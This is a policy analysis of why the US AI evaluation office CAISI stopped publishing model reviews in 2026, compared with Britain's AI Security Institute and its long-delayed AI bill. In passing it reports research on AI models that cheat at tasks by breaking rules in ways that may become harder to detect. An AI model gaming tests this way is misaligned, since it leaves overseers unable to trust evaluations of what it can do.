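In its first year under the new name, CAISI had little money but produced work steadily. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It started a project on standards for AI agents, systems that can act on their own, and NIST promised guidance in the following months, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It also agreed to help other federal agencies assess AI tools (Smith 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*).

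| Date | Money and instructions | Public output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| February–March 2026 | | AI agent project; agreement to help federal agencies |
| April 2026 | White House removes CAISI's new director after four days | |
| 1 May 2026 | | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Commerce later deletes a web page about the new testing agreements | Agreements with three more companies |
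| 2 June 2026 | President signs an order on AI testing | |
| By 9 June 2026 | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to pause its public reports | Evaluations stop appearing |
| 16 June 2026 | NIST presents the $28 million request | |
| November 2026 | No permanent director; allocation still $10 million | Still not publishing |

The Wall Street Journal reported the pause on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's order. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

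On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He shared the administration's concern for security but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter cites the Journal, so it does not independently confirm the instruction. CAISI's continued silence is better evidence of it. Members of Congress began asking about the silence in August, and by 8 November CAISI had still not resumed publication, according to ABC News.

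Nothing in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), forbids CAISI from publishing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

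### Why a staff shortage does not explain the silence

A shortage of testers would make reports fewer, later or less thorough, but it would not normally stop all of them in the same week as an instruction. CAISI had published an evaluation five weeks earlier with the same budget. Editing a finished evaluation for publication takes far less work than testing a model, so if the Journal was right that testing continued, CAISI was still doing most of the work.

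The budget request also suggests that the government wants the tests, even though it has stopped the results from coming out. NIST said that it would use the extra money for testing, including studies of threats from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. The request is weaker evidence of what the administration wanted in June than its date suggests, because officials prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed the White House that spring. However, NIST was still presenting the request a week after the reported pause.

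NIST, CAISI's parent, was still free to expand its evaluation work and to announce it. On 27 July it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The restriction seems to have been on releasing results about particular models.

Since June, the silence may also have had other causes. The director who took over in April resigned after a few months, the head of NIST is filling in, and other staff have left. Even if the White House lifted the pause, the office might still publish less. An observer who saw the $10 million in funding, the departures and the lack of a permanent director in November could easily mistake the effect of the White House's instruction for a lack of capacity.

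### The case for secrecy

National security is a good reason for the pause. A report describing how a model breaks into computers, or how its safeguards fail, could help an attacker. The president had just set up a classified testing process, and officials may have wanted to agree on what was safe to release before CAISI published anything more. A two-month pause for that purpose would be easy to defend.

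The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the classified tests. CAISI was still not publishing 14 weeks after that date, so the White House needs to update its original justification, but it has not done so. It did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The classified tests also cover only hacking ability, whereas CAISI's published work compared Chinese and American models more broadly. Budd argued that these reports helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese systems. Officials could have held back the dangerous details and let CAISI publish the rest.

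None of this disproves the security explanation, because outsiders cannot examine a classified reason. But even if the explanation is correct, CAISI stopped because someone above it withheld permission, not because it lacked staff. The security risk bears on whether that decision was right.

Rivalry inside the government is another possibility. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names no leader from the Commerce Department. By November CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften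 its findings to please the industry.

If the White House moved the work because it thought CAISI was too small, its choice of replacements was odd. The NSA has expertise in cybersecurity, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order relies on existing money and leaves the agencies' technical roles unclear.

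There is little evidence of industry capture. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, publicly asked for CAISI to get more money and support. That doesn't show what other companies said in private, but a critic alleging capture would need to identify a company that asked for the silence and show that officials acted on the request.

### What the export-control action shows

Another part of the Commerce Department acted very quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the Journal's report, the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

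The bureau's directive is a poor comparison for CAISI's work. The bureau has legal powers over exports and only had to send a directive to one company, while CAISI has no such powers and has to measure what a model can do. The bureau could have acted just as fast whether CAISI had 30 employees or 300, so the bureau's speed is almost no evidence about CAISI's staffing.

The Commerce Department's leaders, who are above CAISI, could issue a decision within days when they and the White House wanted one, so slow approvals inside the department are unlikely to explain five months of silence. The decision also gives the security explanation some support, since officials who restricted a model so abruptly may well have thought it dangerous to publish test results too. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some people suspected that the dispute influenced the decision.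 The administration's allies deny this.

CAISI's part in the episode is more informative than the bureau's speed. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. CAISI could apparently test a new model in time to be useful, even with its small budget, but nobody had to take its findings into account.

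The best-supported explanation for the missing evaluations is a decision by CAISI's superiors. The main reasons for doubt are that the account of the instruction rests on unnamed sources and that CAISI has since lost staff. The instruction itself, with any stated reasons, and a dated list of the evaluations CAISI has finished since May would settle the matter. If the list is long, CAISI lacks permission, but if it is empty, the departures or the loss of access to models may have done more damage than the Journal's sources expected.

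A delay in CAISI's standards work would need a separate explanation, because the reported pause covered only model reviews, and guidance on AI agents takes many hours of expert time. If that guidance is late, a staff shortage is a reasonable first guess, given IFP's figures. Time sheets showing how many people worked on the guidance before and after June would test that guess.

### Britain's better-funded institute

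Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister said in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the institute deals with serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leaves bias and free speech to others.

Two estimates imply that the British institute's budget is roughly $80–90 million, though they use different figures for CAISI's funding. ABC News says that CAISI gets about an eighth as much as the British institute, based on CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer says that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, based on the $15 million that includes the loan. The British government's autumn Budget added £500 million for AI, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that this also pays for cyber defences and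 for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The release does not give the institute's share.

The British institute has used its money to hire experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had over a hundred technical experts. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which may have reported its findings privately.

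The British institute has also published research on models that "cheat" at tasks by breaking the rules, as described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

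Burnham had asked for the letter to be published. The two governments made opposite decisions about what their experts could tell the public, but in both countries the decision was a politician's, so the British institute's openness depends partly on having a superior who wants it.

The institute can be slow to answer requests it has no obvious reason to resist. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee's letter does not show whether the institute was busy, was reluctant, or needed a minister's approval.

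The institute has no legal right to examine models. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that in 2024 MPs found it had been unable to test some developers' models before release. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the same weakness among ten gaps. Companies still do not have to give the institute early access, report incidents to it or act when it disagrees with their safety assessments, and more staff would not change that.

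The British institute lacks the power to require access, an incapacity that only the government and Parliament can repair. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the leading American companies already give the institute a good deal of access. A dated list of its access requests, including which companies refused or delayed, would show whether the lack of this power has prevented important tests.

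### The bill that has not appeared

The government promised to deal with this in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws and mentioned requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

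People expected a draft AI bill at the end of 2024, and the government then signalled a consultation for late 2025, but neither appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes. Burnham became prime minister in July, and by September there was still no progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

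Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in the autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and its copyright law already made training a frontier model illegal. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that no country could solve the problem alone.

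The copyright argument is the easiest to check, and it is weak. A lawyer at the firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from breaking a ban. American and Chinese companies also make most of the models that worry MPs, so a limit on training in Britain has little effect on them.

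Narayan also made a more serious argument about capability. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors in 1833, and that Britain should likewise build expertise before it relies on law. But Parliament created those inspectors and gave them their powers by passing an act. The institute now has more than a hundred experts, so Britain's expertise is further along than its legislation.

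A shortage of people able to write legislation is an unlikely explanation. In May 2026 the government had room for bills on late payments, visitor levies and major sporting events. Those subjects are simpler than AI, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a closer comparison. It covers data centres and requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A government that can draft those duties can probably draft a duty for AI developers to report incidents, which is one of the measures the Commons committee wants.

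Ministers therefore seem to have delayed the bill mainly by choice. They had two years, a stated commitment and enough capacity for other technical laws, but they put AI legislation behind other business. They may have had legitimate reasons for their reluctance. Rules that bind only in Britain might lead foreign companies to withhold their models, and ministers may not have known which requirements would work. The change of prime minister also interrupted any plans they had.

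That change has not yet provided a good incentive test. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. His priorities shifted only in late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's letter. He has since set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but the announcement does not mention a frontier AI bill.

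The Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. It also says that work on an international agreement must not delay protection at home, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If ministers produce a bill soon without hiring many more lawyers, that will be good evidence that it was delayed because they gave it low priority.

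The drafts from 2024 and 2025 could resolve the question sooner. If a complete bill was waiting for parliamentary time, that would confirm that ministers held it back, and the papers of the cabinet committee that allocates that time should show why. If officials never settled on a text, the government may have been less sure of what it wanted than its promise implied.

### When technology outruns the rule

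Both governments could defend their caution by pointing to how fast AI changes, since a rule based on today's models may be out of date before it takes effect. The Commons committee accepts that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks and says regulation must become more flexible to keep up.

The risk that a standard will become obsolete is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Suppose a standard takes 18 months to write and becomes outdated 24 months after drafting starts, so it is useful for six months. If the body waits a year to start and the technology keeps changing at the same pace, the standard is still useful for only six months, and everyone goes without it for an extra year. European standards take six years on average, and a standard that took that long in this example would be obsolete four years before it appeared, whenever work began.

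Waiting helps only if the rule will then be quicker to write or last longer, for example because the technology is about to stabilise or a study will soon show what to measure. Otherwise the remedy is to write the rule faster or leave out the parts that will go out of date. A limit based on a particular test score may last a few months, but a duty to report incidents or let inspectors examine a model could last for decades. The American order lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers, so its coverage need not go out of date. Fear of obsolescence is therefore a fair reason to keep technical thresholds out of a British bill, but a poor one for having no bill.

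Fast-moving technology also changes how the resource and incentive tests behave. While a body drafts a rule, new developments force it to redo some of the work. The delay formula then becomes:

time to finish = work / (people assigned − new work arriving each month)

Suppose that body B's four employees must finish a rule that takes 240 person-months of work, and that changes in the technology add two person-months every month. They need 240 / (4 − 2) = 120 months, instead of the 60 they would need in a stable field. Doubling the staff cuts the 120 months to 240 / (8 − 2) = 40, a third of the time, whereas in a stable field it would halve the time. If the technology adds four person-months every month, the original four employees never finish.

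Body A, whose leaders assign four of its 40 people, is just as slow as B. If new leaders assign 20 people, the time falls from 120 months to about 13. Adding staff and increasing commitment both have larger effects when the technology is changing, so either test should give a clearer result. But a small, fully committed body can then look as though it doesn't intend to finish, which is a reason to be careful before blaming CAISI's staff if their guidance on AI agents keeps being delayed.

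Comparison tasks also become outdated faster. IFP expects that tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates. The British institute's research on cheating suggests they may not last that long, because more capable models may break the rules in ways that are harder to detect. An office that evaluated a model quickly in 2025 may need much longer to get a trustworthy result for that model's successor, even if the office's staff and willingness haven't changed.

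Britain partly meets the earlier test for a justified wait, because its institute is collecting facts about the risks. The institute has now told the prime minister that AI may outpace human control, and he has called the danger urgent. Ministers who want to postpone the bill further need to say what else they are waiting to learn.
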